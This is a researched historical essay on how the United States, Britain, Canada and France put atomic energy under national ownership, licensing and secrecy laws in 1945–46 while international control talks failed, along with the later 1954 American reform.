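# National control of a dangerous technology before any international agreement exists

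## Why governments legislated alone in 1945 and 1946

Interim control is a state's control of a hazardous technology under its own law while it hopes for, or negotiates, an international agreement on the same subject. States need it because the hazard exists as soon as somebody can build the technology, while a treaty takes years to negotiate and may never be agreed. In the meantime, a government has to decide who may mine, build, experiment, publish and sell. If it decides nothing, anybody with enough money may do all of these.

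Atomic energy is the fullest example of national control before an international agreement. Between October 1945 and November 1946, France, the United States, Canada and Britain each put atomic energy under a public body or a minister, while their diplomats worked towards an international scheme that they failed to agree on. Biologists faced a milder form of the problem in the 1970s, when they learned to splice DNA from different species, and legislatures now face it with the most capable AI models, whose development no treaty governs.

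A government that wants interim control has to settle four matters. It must decide what the state will own outright and what others may do under licence. It must decide which information to keep secret and how to punish people who disclose it. It must also have somebody supervise the officials who hold these powers, because a law about a technology that nobody yet understands usually leaves them wide discretion. Finally, legislators may provide for the law to end, for instance through a supersession clause, which makes a national law give way to a later international agreement. Secrecy makes officials harder to supervise, as American scientists pointed out within weeks of seeing the first bill.

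### The physics behind the laws

Nearly all the uranium in mined ore is the isotope uranium 238, and less than one per cent is the lighter isotope uranium 235. When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium 235, the nucleus releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Natural uranium cannot explode, because the uranium 238 in it absorbs too many of the neutrons.

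Engineers can turn uranium ore into bomb material in two ways. They can enrich the uranium, raising its share of uranium 235, as the wartime works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did. Or they can run a slow, steady chain reaction in a reactor, as at Hanford, Washington, where some of the uranium 238 captures neutrons and decays into plutonium, which chemists then separate out. A reactor can also turn thorium, another metal found in ore, into a form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction.

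The laws reached so far into civil life because of the reactor route. A reactor that supplies heat for electricity makes plutonium as it runs, so a government cannot forbid bomb plants without also controlling power plants. When the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, introduced his bill on 8 October 1946, he told Parliament that there was no exact line between plants for civil power and plants for military use (Hansard, 1946).

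The US Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* defined both the materials used in atomic bombs and the raw materials needed to make them. Source material meant uranium, thorium and anything else "peculiarly essential" to producing fissionable material, with ores included only above a certain concentration. Fissionable material meant plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 235, and any other material able to release substantial energy through a chain reaction. The new regulator, a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), could add substances to either class, but needed the President's approval to add a source material. Nobody in 1946 knew which other substances might prove important. Congress acknowledged this in the Act's opening section, which called atomic energy a field of "unknown factors" and said any law on it would need revision from time to time.

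### A bill drafted before the bomb fell

American officials took up domestic control while the bomb was still a secret. Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime scientific research, and his close colleague James Conant, the president of Harvard, had raised it with President Roosevelt and Secretary of War Henry Stimson, as Bush recounted in Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*. In May 1945 Stimson, with President Truman's approval, set up a committee to advise on the bomb and on what should follow it. He called it the Interim Committee because a permanent body was to replace it, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Interim Committee* (2014), and its remit included the legislation needed for post-war controls.

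The committee's members did not expect the American monopoly to last. At the end of May, according to a US Department of Energy history, most of those present wanted to protect atomic secrets for the time being but conceded that others would catch up. A meeting with industrialists on 1 June convinced them that the United States was three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union in building the plants needed to make bombs. On 6 June Stimson told Truman that the committee was considering a domestic law, and that its members generally favoured international agreements to make all nuclear research public, with a system of inspection.

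Two War Department lawyers, Brigadier General Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, wrote the first draft of the domestic bill. The Interim Committee discussed it on 19 July 1945, three days after the first atomic test. Bush and Conant had brought a tentative memorandum on a mechanism for international control within the United Nations, but the members postponed that discussion until after the Potsdam Conference, when the full committee could attend, and turned to the bill (Interim Committee, 1945).

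Conant disliked the sweeping power over research that the draft gave the future commission. He accepted control of the material, but he wanted a quantity limit below which university laboratories could experiment freely. Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested basing the limit on the energy released. The members agreed that the bill should require the commission to set this limit. Bush asked for a plain statement that the commission would normally rely on universities for basic research, because the bill would otherwise conflict with his plan for a national science foundation.

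He also found the censorship provisions too broad. He wanted the law to permit any publication that did not endanger national security, and to require the commission to write rules to that effect. The others generally agreed, arguing that the country might lose its lead if the government restricted publication too tightly. They disagreed about seats for military officers. They saw no need for the commission to control imports and exports, and Marbury thought it unnecessary to spell out any power to make international agreements. Two Army lieutenants, both lawyers, took the draft to rewrite.

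On 6 August 1945, the day of the Hiroshima bombing, Truman promised to recommend a commission to control atomic power within the United States. He made the promise in a White House statement, reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Truman Reports, "It is an Atomic Bomb"*, which also announced that the government would withhold the production processes for the present.

Truman sent Congress his proposals on 3 October and gave practical reasons for haste (Truman Library, 1945). The government owned two vast plants and employed a large organisation of scientists and engineers, many of whom were thinking of leaving because they could not tell what national policy would be. The Army had built all this under wartime powers, and the war was over. Truman asked for a commission that would take over the government's plants and stocks, buy or compulsorily acquire minerals, grant licences and issue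 security regulations. It would also set the conditions under which anyone could produce, use, import or export the materials, which gave it the power over trade that the Interim Committee had thought unnecessary in July.

In the same message, Truman told Congress that the essential theory was already widely known and that foreign researchers could catch up in time. He proposed talks with Britain and Canada first and other nations afterwards, excluding the manufacture of the bomb. But he wanted the domestic law "regardless of the course of discussions" abroad, and did not present it as a bargaining position or a substitute for a treaty.

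### The scientists' revolt

Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the War Department's bill that same day. Accounts conflict on whether other government agencies had approved it. Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill*, a page from the Energy Department's history of the bomb project, says the affected agencies approved the bill before Truman gave his support. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* says it went to Congress without clearance from the Bureau of the Budget or any other agency.

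May allowed only one day of public hearings, on 9 October. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, testified in favour of the bill, as did Bush and Conant, who had wanted the draft narrowed in July. Bush argued that the United States needed a suitable domestic law because, in a nationalistic world, every people would seek an equal footing in anything so powerful. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence found the bill acceptable. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, gave it half-hearted support, according to Time's *Terribly More Terrible*, and warned that total control should not become the "pattern for the future".

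Many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge objected to the proposed prison terms and fines for security breaches, and to what they saw as a plan to keep the Army in charge of their field in peacetime. Leo Szilard, Harold Urey and Edward Condon, physical scientists from the wartime project, protested that holding only one day of hearings was an abuse, and May conceded a second, on 18 October. Szilard and the physicist H. L. Anderson testified that day that such a strict law would keep young scientists out of the field.

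Szilard also submitted a petition from the Chicago and Oak Ridge associations, which made the sharper criticism. The petitioners noted that neither the commission nor its administrator answered to the President or anybody else in making and enforcing policy. Because the same officials would write the security regulations, they could hide decisions that outsiders might want to criticise, and so would be "virtually immune" from review. Scientists from several of the laboratories added that the bill required the commission to promote science and the general welfare but gave nobody a way to hold it to that. In July, Bush had asked for a statement of intent on university research, the kind of provision these critics thought worthless.

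Loyalty to Oppenheimer was strong at Los Alamos, and *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) reports that Willy Higinbotham wrote from there to the Chicago group on 16 October that opinion on the campaign was still divided. By the end of the month the four main sites had agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week. The campaigners argued that civilians should control atomic energy, that secrecy would damage science, and that the weapons needed international control. Time's *The Guilty Men* reported that a few were convinced that nationalising atomic research would be a fatal error, and talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. In November the activists founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a large union federation, supported them.

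Senator Arthur Vandenberg used a procedural manoeuvre to hold up the bill in the Senate. When May's committee reported it to the House, Time's *Hold That Monster* called it a foregone conclusion that the bill would not pass as it stood. John Snyder, one of Truman's senior officials, gave him an analysis criticising the bill's neglect of peaceful research. Truman withdrew his support before the end of November.

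Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut, who had secured the chair of a new Senate committee on atomic energy, then started again with Condon as the committee's adviser. The committee held daily hearings until 20 December, when McMahon introduced a replacement bill. Groves objected that its security was weak and that it gave the armed forces too small a part. A spy case in February 1946 led to changes in the bill's secrecy provisions. The Senate passed it on 1 June and the House on 20 July, according to Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill*, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. The law, often called the McMahon Act, kept the government's monopoly and moved it from the Army to the AEC, which took over on 1 January 1947. The scientists got less than they had hoped for, as last-minute changes brought back heavy punishments for passing on nuclear secrets, according to the entry on the *US Atomic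 Energy Act of 1946* at The President and the Bomb, a site to which the historian Alex Wellerstein contributes.

Congress took ten months to pass a law that Truman had called urgent. It could take that long because the Army already held the plants, the stocks and most of the knowledge. In the meantime, Groves ran the complex on a policy that another of the Department of Energy's histories describes as "hold the line", keeping the plants sound and trying to keep the staff. A state that does not own the technology at the outset lacks this control while its legislators debate.

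### Britain, Canada and France

In November 1945 Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, met in Washington and agreed to seek international control through the United Nations, which set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 (separate from the American AEC). Attlee's government published its domestic bill on 1 May 1946 but did not bring it to a second reading, the main Commons debate on a bill's principles, until 8 October. The bill gave its powers to an existing minister, the Minister of Supply. The King gave his assent on 6 November, according to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act 1946*.

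Attlee was careful to deny that government control of atomic energy was another nationalisation. He said that only a government could pay for the work, since the programme already approved would cost about £30 million and he expected to spend much more. He also warned that uncontrolled experiments might end in disaster, and said that the military uses would need the closest government control whether or not the United Nations found a solution. Truman had taken the same position on military uses the year before.

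Canada began work on its Atomic Energy Control Act on 20 September 1945, and the Act received assent on 31 August 1946. Its declared purposes, quoted in the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Nuclear Regulation*, were to control atomic energy at home and to let Canada take an effective part in international control.

France acted first and had a different aim. Charles de Gaulle's provisional government created the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique by an ordinance dated 30 October 1945. The reasons given in the *Ordonnance instituant un Commissariat français à l'énergie atomique* (1945) focus on France keeping its place in atomic research. The new body was to do that research, organise the search for ores and advise the government in negotiating international agreements.

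The fullest argument for legislating alone came from the British opposition. Richard Law, speaking for the Conservatives, supported the bill even though he said it looked just like the socialist measures his party usually voted against. He argued that no physical defence against the bomb was in sight, so the only real defence was an international authority, which could not work until each state had control at home. He also argued that Britain was in "a kind of interim position" with no agreement in prospect, and had to keep up with every other country until one was reached. He knew this could sound like an incitement to an arms race, but said that a race in which Britain came last alarmed him more.

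The first reason is sound, but it supports only a law that lets a government find and account for material. An international inspector can do little in a country whose own government does not know where its uranium is, and Attlee defended the bill's unusual powers of entry and inspection partly on that ground. Law's other reason calls for rapid production and for secrecy about industrial methods, which give other states cause for suspicion while the talks go on. According to the Department of Energy, the talks, in which the United States put forward the Baruch Plan for an international authority, eventually collapsed over national security and sovereignty. The national laws remained, with only the second reason to support them.

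## What the state owned and what it licensed

In 1946 the US Congress controlled atomic energy through ownership and licensing. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) owned all fissionable material and nearly every plant that made it, so no private person had a right to hold either. Firms needed an AEC licence to handle uranium and thorium once they had been mined, to manufacture plants for producing fissionable material, or to use atomic energy for anything other than research and medicine.

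Truman had argued for this division in a letter to Senator McMahon dated 1 February 1946 (Truman Library, 1946). He wanted the government to be the only owner and producer of fissionable material, because he thought the disadvantages of a monopoly were small compared with the danger of letting anyone else own or make substances that affected the safety of the whole country. He left source material out of the monopoly and wanted private firms to develop devices that used atomic energy. To spread the benefits widely, he proposed requiring patent owners to license these devices to anyone at a regulated royalty, which would still give them a reason to invent.

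Under his scheme, only the government would make fissionable material, and industry would use it under licence. This required a clear boundary between making and using, but a power reactor does both at once. Congress wrote both the monopoly and the licensing into the Act, and for reactors the monopoly prevailed.

### Ownership

Under section 5, title to all fissionable material in the United States passed to the AEC, including any made in the future. People who already owned some, or who later made some lawfully in research they had paid for themselves, were entitled to compensation. The AEC could let them keep the material in their laboratories, but they could not own it. If the AEC later classified another substance as fissionable, existing stocks of it became public property too. Congress also banned private imports and exports of fissionable material, and forbade anybody to take part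 "directly or indirectly" in producing it abroad.

This was a cheap nationalisation, because the Army already held nearly everything and there were few private owners to compensate.

Section 4 made the AEC the exclusive owner of the plants, except for research facilities that, "in the opinion of the Commission", could not make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. This exception resembled the quantity limit Conant had wanted for universities, but Congress set no number, so a laboratory near the limit had to ask the AEC whether it was exempt.

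Private companies nonetheless ran the plants. Section 4 allowed the AEC to hire contractors, who could not subcontract without its permission and had to follow its safety and security rules, report on their work and submit to "frequent inspection". The President decided at least once a year how much material the plants should make. According to the AEC's *Second Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1947), the AEC ran none of its major production or research programmes directly. Carbide and Carbon Chemicals operated the uranium enrichment works at Oak Ridge, and General Electric made plutonium at Hanford. At the end of May 1947 the programme employed 41,513 people, of whom 4,133 were on the AEC's payroll, so about nine in ten worked for contractors. The companies did not own the material or decide how much to make, but they did learn how to make it.

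In section 11, Congress barred new patents on inventions useful solely for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones with compensation. If an invention also had other uses, its patent remained valid for those, but the owner could not enforce it against production, weapons work or research in the field. Anyone who invented something useful for production or weapons had to send the AEC a complete description, usually within sixty days, unless a patent application already contained one.

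Inventions for peaceful uses stayed in private hands under something close to Truman's plan. If a patent was essential to using atomic energy, and the purposes of the Act required wider access to it, the AEC had to declare it "affected with the public interest". The AEC and all its section 7 licensees could then use the invention for a reasonable royalty, and no court could stop them. If the parties could not agree on the royalty, the AEC set it, taking into account how much of the research federal money had paid for.

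Critics called the patent section "socialistic", according to *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights. The post also quotes Byron Miller, who helped to write the law, on a senator who defended the section, concluding that it would protect secrecy and serve the public in a field that taxpayers had paid for entirely. That argument was strong in 1946, when nearly all the relevant research was the government's own, but it would weaken as companies began to spend their own money on reactors.

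### Licences

The Act contained three licensing systems, with different exemptions and different instructions to the AEC.

| Section | Activity that needed a licence | Exempt | Instructions to the AEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4(e) | Making, transferring or acquiring a plant for producing fissionable material | Research and development in the United States | Restrict the production and distribution of plants so as to serve the Act's policies |
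| 5(b) | Transferring, receiving or exporting source material after its removal from the ground | Quantities that the AEC considered unimportant | Secure enough material for the programme; prevent uses "inconsistent with the national welfare" |
| 7 | Making or exporting a device that used atomic energy, or using atomic energy or fissionable material at all | Research and development; medical therapy | Report to Congress and wait before issuing any licence; license on a non-exclusive basis; guard against monopoly |

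Most of the AEC's discretion came from short recurring phrases. It could not license a transfer of source material, or grant a section 7 licence, if "in the opinion of the Commission" the licence would be "inimical to the common defense and security". It could set whatever standards for source material licences "it may deem necessary". Because the test was the AEC's own judgment, a rejected applicant could not win simply by showing that the transaction was harmless. Congress let the courts review AEC decisions, but the applicant would have had to challenge an opinion whose grounds might be secret.

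The supply ground was broad in a different way, because it let the AEC refuse uranium to a manufacturer who wanted it for an ordinary industrial purpose if the AEC needed the uranium itself. The AEC was therefore regulating a market in which it was also the most interested buyer.

Congress was much more specific in section 7, because it was deciding how a new industry would begin. Whenever the AEC thought a non-military use had become practical, it had to report to the President on the facts, the likely social, political, economic and international effects, and any legislation it recommended. The President then sent the report to Congress. The AEC could not license that use until Congress had been in session for 90 days after receiving the report, not counting days when either House had adjourned for more than three days. If Congress did nothing in that time, the AEC could go ahead.

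The AEC then had to issue non-exclusive licences and supply fuel as far as it had any. An applicant had to show a useful purpose in proportion to the material it would consume, be equipped to meet safety standards, and agree to hand over technical information that would help other licensees enter the field. Each licence ran for a fixed period, and the AEC could revoke it at any time. If a licence might foster a monopoly or restrain trade, the AEC had to refuse it or attach conditions, in consultation with the Attorney General.

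These limits applied to the AEC only after it had decided to act. The 90 days began with a report, and the Act let the AEC judge when a use was "sufficiently developed to be of practical value". The AEC could keep the industry closed without refusing any application by concluding that it was too early for a report.

Inspections and reports supported both state ownership and licensing. Section 10 allowed the AEC to demand records and reports from researchers and section 7 licensees and to inspect their work. The AEC had to inspect research projects frequently if they made any fissionable material. Section 5 added reports on the ownership, refining and shipment of source material, but exempted ore still in the ground and any reporting that the AEC thought would discourage prospectors.

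### Ore, plutonium and a power station in 1947

In 1947, a Colorado mining company needed no AEC licence to dig up uranium ore for sale. The AEC's licensing power began only after the material's "removal from its place of deposit in nature", and only if the ore was rich enough to count as source material. On public land, Congress had reserved the uranium for the United States. If the AEC required a company to deliver that ore, it had to pay for the discovery, mining and other work, plus a profit, but not for the value of the ore in the ground.

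The company needed a licence to ship the ore to a buyer, under a regulation that took effect on 31 March 1947. This was the first formal regulation that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had made under any of the three systems, and the AEC's New York office administered it. The company also had to file reports so that the AEC could compile a complete record of stocks and shipments. The AEC told Congress that it had consulted almost every affected group while drafting the rules, and that these groups had accepted them at once.

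The company's main difficulty was finding a customer. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Third Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1948) describes a uranium industry on the Colorado Plateau in which uranium was a by-product of vanadium mining and only government purchases kept any operation going. The AEC meant to buy from private producers and mine as little as possible itself, because it believed that firms competing for profit would be better at finding new deposits. It could guarantee prices, and it could also requisition ore with compensation. But it warned mine operators not to commit themselves to supplying it without a definite contract or a published purchase schedule. A mining firm therefore depended on the AEC's buying policy at least as much as on its licence.

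Unlike the mining company, a university that wanted a few milligrams of plutonium for research was exempt from section 7. But it could not buy the plutonium, because the AEC owned it all. It had to apply to the AEC, which could distribute material for research with or without charge but kept the title. Congress directed the AEC to release enough for "widespread independent research", as far as practicable, but never enough for one applicant to build a bomb. The AEC could first set aside what it needed. It had to refuse any applicant that lacked proper safety equipment or whose possession of the material it considered a threat to security. It also had to recall the plutonium if the university used it for a purpose not disclosed in its application.

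The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could exempt unimportant quantities of uranium ore from its controls, but the Atomic Energy Act contained no equivalent exemption for plutonium, however small the amount. A university could lawfully make plutonium in a small research reactor, but the AEC owned what it produced. The university could claim compensation and had to accept frequent inspections.

Most university scientists wanted radioactive isotopes that reactors produced as by-products and that could not sustain a chain reaction. These were easier to get than bomb material because they came under a milder rule, which required the AEC to give preference to research and medicine. During 1947 the AEC sent more than 1,800 shipments of them to nearly 300 institutions, which had to publish their results. Universities could also take part in the AEC's own laboratories, as 29 did at the Argonne laboratory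 near Chicago. For academic research, the state's monopoly worked largely as a supply service, with generous terms for everything except bomb material.

Section 4 would have forbidden an electricity company to own a power reactor fuelled with natural uranium, because the reactor would make plutonium and therefore count as a plant for producing fissionable material. The exemption for research facilities too small to make enough material for a bomb could hardly have covered a reactor large enough for a power station. A licence under section 4(e) would not have helped, because it covered the making and transfer of such plants and left the ban on private ownership in place. By July 1947 the AEC had only begun to draft its regulation for those licences. Until it had one, it controlled exports of plant by keeping in touch with manufacturers and using the Commerce Department's export controls.

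Section 7 offered no way round this. It covered the use of atomic energy, including in power stations, but its licences could not permit any activity in which fissionable material "is produced incident to such activity", outside the AEC's own plants and research. A reactor fuelled with almost pure uranium 235 would have made very little plutonium, but the AEC owned all the uranium 235 and could supply it for commercial use only to a section 7 licensee. It could not license anyone under section 7 until it had sent its report to Congress and the 90 days had passed.

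The company could lawfully have bought electricity from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), because Section 7 allowed the AEC to sell utilities the energy that its production plants gave off, under contracts that kept resale prices reasonable. The company could also have worked as a contractor on an AEC-owned reactor. There was no commercial reactor for it to buy. In July 1947 the AEC said any estimate of when large-scale commercial plants would be feasible was speculative, and it expected them to need several basic advances in physics, chemistry and metallurgy.

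### Britain's single minister

Parliament gave Britain's Minister of Supply control over much the same things, with far fewer rules on how he used it. The Atomic Energy Act 1946 did not itself nationalise anything. Section 8 let the Minister compulsorily acquire uranium and other listed substances, stocks of minerals, and any plant designed for atomic energy or for research into it, even if the plant had to be detached from the land. Section 9 let him take over a company's place in a contract for atomic work. The Act provided compensation in both cases. The Minister could build up a state monopoly gradually or leave private firms alone.

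Section 10 worked the same way. An activity stayed lawful until the Minister made an order prohibiting it, and after that it needed his licence. The order could cover the mining of specified ores and almost any dealing in the listed substances, including their acquisition, use, disposal and export. It could also cover plant, including power stations and laboratory equipment for research, whereas the United States exempted research from two of its three licensing systems.

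Parliament attached one positive duty to these powers, which was that the Minister had to issue licences, as far as practicable, so that materials and plant were available for research and education, medical and biological purposes, and commercial purposes that did not involve atomic energy. The list did not include private production of atomic energy, so the Minister could permit or refuse it as he saw fit. The section on licensing contained no waiting period, no rule against exclusive licences and no antitrust check. Parliament could annul an order within forty days but had no similar power over a licence.

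British inspection powers went further than American ones. Under section 4, the Minister could serve a written notice on anybody, requiring regular returns of their materials, plant and contracts, and any other information about their atomic work. Under section 5, his inspectors could enter any premises where they had reasonable grounds to believe that atomic work was going on or that the materials were present. They could copy documents and take them away for up to seven days. These powers applied whether or not the occupier held a licence, so the Minister could look for work that nobody had told him about. Parliament also allowed the Minister and those he authorised to use patented inventions for atomic purposes that he thought necessary, a provision it recast in 1949.

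The House of Commons debated the licensing clause in detail on 11 October 1946 (Hansard, 1946). John Wilmot, the Minister of Supply, first widened it with an amendment to cover ores such as pitchblende as well as the substances extracted from them. The amendment left out ore still in the ground, because otherwise people might commit an offence by owning the land above it.

Richard Law, who had supported the bill for the Conservatives, wanted the Minister to consult the Lord President of the Council, who was responsible for research in general. He feared that a production minister with many other duties would neglect research in the rush to produce. The Attorney-General replied that all ministers were responsible for one another's decisions, and that naming one of them in the law would imply that the Minister need not consult the others. Law withdrew his amendment.

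Ian Mikardo, a Labour member, proposed that the Minister report to Parliament at least once every session the name of every licence holder and the number and character of the licences. Mikardo accepted that the work had to be secret and that the Minister needed power to delegate some of it. He thought Parliament could track the number of licences to see how far the Minister was handing out a public responsibility, without learning scientific secrets. He added politely that he had in mind some future minister, less able than Wilmot and with less respect for the House.

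Eric Fletcher supported him on legal grounds. He argued that Parliament was placing a duty on the Minister to issue research licences, and that members could not tell whether the Minister was performing it unless they knew who had received them. Frank Beswick argued that Parliament ought to know which firms were handling the sums involved, since the bill provided £30 million to begin with and the Americans had spent some 2,200 million dollars. Sir Walter Smiles, however, advised Wilmot to refuse because international negotiations were in progress.

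Wilmot rejected the amendment. He said so few people in Britain did this work that a list of names with the character of their licences might reveal what the bill was meant to protect. Members could ask parliamentary questions instead, he said. Fletcher asked whether a question would obtain the names, and Wilmot said no, because a minister had to be free to withhold an answer in the public interest. Raymond Blackburn found the danger far-fetched, since the American government's own published account of the bomb project had named the companies and universities involved. Wilmot answered that he was thinking of the future. He admitted that requiring licences from scientists in their own laboratories was "very distasteful", but argued that it would be unfair to publish their lines of work as well. He said the government was bound to be the only body with enough information to judge what was safe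 to reveal.

Mikardo withdrew the amendment, hoping that Wilmot would stay in office for many years, although he had argued that the law should not depend on who the Minister was. Wilmot's worry about a small field had some merit, because one name beside one type of plant could reveal a research programme. But it applied to publishing the character of each licence, and Mikardo had said he was not asking what the licences were for. Publishing only the number of licences, or giving a few members a confidential list, would have met most of Wilmot's concern. In the United States, the AEC's public report of July 1947 named the companies that ran its main plants, although a name revealed less in a programme of that size.

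### How the monopoly gave way

By the early 1950s critics of the American Act complained that it limited private enterprise, gave too much weight to military work and kept too much secret, according to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld recount in *Atomic Energy Acts* that Republicans on the congressional committee for atomic energy had begun drafting amendments in 1950 but did not yet have the AEC's support. The AEC was moving in the same direction more slowly. It had set up five teams of two companies each to study nuclear power, *Time* reported.

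In May 1953 the AEC asked Congress to change the law, sending a draft bill and a policy statement, which Physics Today's *Industrial Atomic Power* (1953) printed in full. The legislation, which the AEC called interim, would let private groups own and operate reactors, let the AEC lease or sell them fissionable material under safeguards, and let reactor owners use and transfer any material the AEC did not buy. The AEC also proposed more generous patent rights and a gradual relaxation of secrecy about reactors.

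The same statement shows that nobody had received a section 7 licence for power. The AEC could not lawfully issue one without the report to Congress that section 7 required, and it wrote that the time for that report was "not yet at hand". It expected the next few years to be a period of development, and Congress replaced the section fifteen months later, so a licence in the interval is very unlikely. The safeguards Congress had written for a civilian power industry, including a 90-day wait and an antitrust check, therefore almost certainly never applied to a power station.

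It is harder to say whether the Act had held the industry back. Some companies were waiting. North American Aviation announced in May 1953 that it had designed a power reactor and could build a pilot plant for ten million dollars. Its chairman said the company was "in the market for customers", and that national policy would determine who they could be. But four industrial groups, in studies the AEC released a few days later, agreed that no reactor built in the very near future could cover its costs by selling electricity alone. They thought a reactor might come closer if its owner could also sell the plutonium it produced, for which the government was the only possible customer. Private ownership would have brought more companies into reactor development before 1953, and perhaps more designs. It would probably not have brought commercial electricity unless the government had subsidized it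 by paying a high enough price for plutonium.

Representative Chet Holifield of California charged that the reform would mainly benefit the companies that already held AEC contracts, which would profit from a programme that taxpayers had funded. Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, denied that this was a giveaway. He said the AEC would hand over none of its plants and would only allow others to own what they had built or bought themselves. Dean was right about the plants, but Holifield's objection was about the experience that contractors had gained under the monopoly at public expense, and that a new entrant would have to pay for.

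According to Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, the Soviet Union's test of a thermonuclear device in August 1953 weakened the case for extreme secrecy, and by 1954 President Eisenhower, the AEC, scientists and industry all favoured a change. Congressional Democrats still held that only the government should run nuclear power plants. In August 1954 Eisenhower signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which opened reactors to private owners and relaxed the rules on sharing with allies.

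Congress kept the ban on private plants for producing fissionable material but made an exception for plants licensed by the AEC, which removed the obstacle that had stopped the electricity company in 1947. The AEC could issue two kinds of licence. It could immediately license a reactor meant to demonstrate that a design could be practical, and was to impose only the minimum regulation needed for security and public safety. Before licensing a commercial reactor, it had to find in writing that the type had practical value. This finding replaced the report to Congress and the 90-day wait, so Congress gave up its chance to stop the industry before it began.

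Fissionable material, which Congress now called special nuclear material and expressly defined to include uranium 233, still belonged to the United States, even when a private reactor had made it. A licensee could possess and use the material. It paid a charge for what a commercial reactor consumed and received a fair price for any plutonium its reactor produced. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the AEC could suspend licences, take the material back or order a reactor to run, with compensation for damage. Because it owned the fuel, the government had power over every reactor in the country without having to own them.

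The AEC still had to issue commercial licences without exclusive rights. It could now grant them for up to forty years, but not to companies under foreign control. It had to refuse any licence it thought would harm security, and Congress added "the health and safety of the public" as a further ground for refusal. Congress left the AEC to work out what safety required.

The 1946 Act required licensees to share technical information so that as many competitors as possible could follow them. Under the 1954 Act they still had to give information to the AEC, but the AEC could use it only for security and safety. The 1954 Act also changed the antitrust check by requiring the AEC to notify the Attorney General before issuing most commercial licences. The Attorney General then had up to 90 days to publish advice on whether the licence would be consistent with antitrust law.

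By 1956 private companies could own reactors, but the President still decided how much fuel would be available for them. In February Eisenhower approved the release of 40,000 kilograms of government-owned nuclear material to fuel reactors at home and abroad. The Atomic Energy Commission issued three construction permits for power reactors in the first half of the year.

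## Secrecy rules and penalties

Inspections and licensing can control uranium and plants, but they do little to stop someone from memorising a reactor design and passing it on for others to copy. In 1946 Congress and Parliament therefore also restricted what people could disclose about atomic energy, even if they had never worked for a government. The American law covered nearly all knowledge of bombs, bomb material and atomic power, but punished disclosure only if the speaker meant harm or had reason to expect it. The British law covered only information about atomic plant, but punished anyone who knowingly disclosed it without permission, whatever the motive.

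### What counted as restricted data

In section 10 of the Act, the US Congress told the AEC to control the spread of "restricted data", meaning all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, or the use of fissionable material to produce power. Data stopped being restricted only if the AEC determined that publishing it would not harm "the common defense and security".

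Congress defined restricted data by subject, regardless of who produced it. The class covered a university physicist's calculation as well as a blueprint from Hanford, and no official had to read or stamp the paper first. For other security information, the US government relies on presidential orders, under which a document is open until an authorised official classifies it. Restricted data is controlled from the moment somebody produces it until the government decides to release it. Relyea (1980–81) calls such information "born classified" in *Information, Secrecy, and Atomic Energy*, and others call it "born secret".

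The rule rests on the idea that a new discovery about atomic energy might be so important that the government could not wait for an official to notice it before restricting it. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of these rules, the rule changed little at first because for many years most American atomic information came from the government's own plants and laboratories. The law did not forbid private researchers to generate restricted data, but it did forbid them to pass it to anyone without authorisation. A researcher without a security clearance could make a discovery and have no legal right to possess the notes on it.

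The AEC later decided that research on new ways of separating isotopes need not be secret from the start. People could do this research openly until it showed a "reasonable potential" for separating practical quantities of bomb material. The exception did not cover gaseous diffusion or the gas centrifuge, which the AEC already knew to be promising.

Only the AEC could release restricted data, and Congress set a strict test for release that did not allow it to weigh the harm of publication against the good. Congress told the AEC to permit and encourage the spread of scientific and technical information, and barred it from writing publication bans into research contracts beyond what the law already prohibited. It also temporarily barred exchanges with other nations on industrial uses. But Congress set no timetable for reviewing restricted data, so officials broke no rule if they released nothing,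 while releasing too much could damage national security.

### How the bill became stricter

McMahon's draft of December 1945 would have left basic science free and restricted only related technical information. It counted theory and "all results capable of accomplishment" as basic science, but not the processes for accomplishing them. Scientists could have published that a certain kind of reactor worked, but not how to build one.

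When the Senate committee held hearings in January 1946, one witness, W. H. Davis, challenged the distinction between basic and technical information. He said that in his experience basic knowledge and practical know-how ran into each other "in indescribable confusion". In February the public learned that Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk who had defected from the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had exposed a Soviet spy ring in Canada that was seeking atomic secrets. The news strengthened Congress's existing doubts that the Espionage Act of 1917 protected atomic information well enough. Members also concluded that weapons, power and atomic science were too closely connected to regulate separately. The final Act dropped the distinction and controlled all information on the three subjects.

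The spy case probably explains the severity of the final text better than it explains the change of definition, since Davis had made his objection weeks before. The case was also a weak argument for controlling outsiders, because the Canadian ring had obtained its information from people with official access, whom secrecy laws already bound. The new definition also covered independent researchers, who had played no part in the affair.

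### Who could see the data

Congress barred the AEC from employing anyone, except in an emergency, until the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had reported on the person's "character, associations, and loyalty". Contractors, researchers with AEC money and firms holding plant or section 7 licences had to promise in writing not to give anyone restricted data until the FBI had reported on that person and the AEC had decided that access would not endanger security. People whom the Manhattan Project had cleared could keep their access while the FBI completed its investigations.

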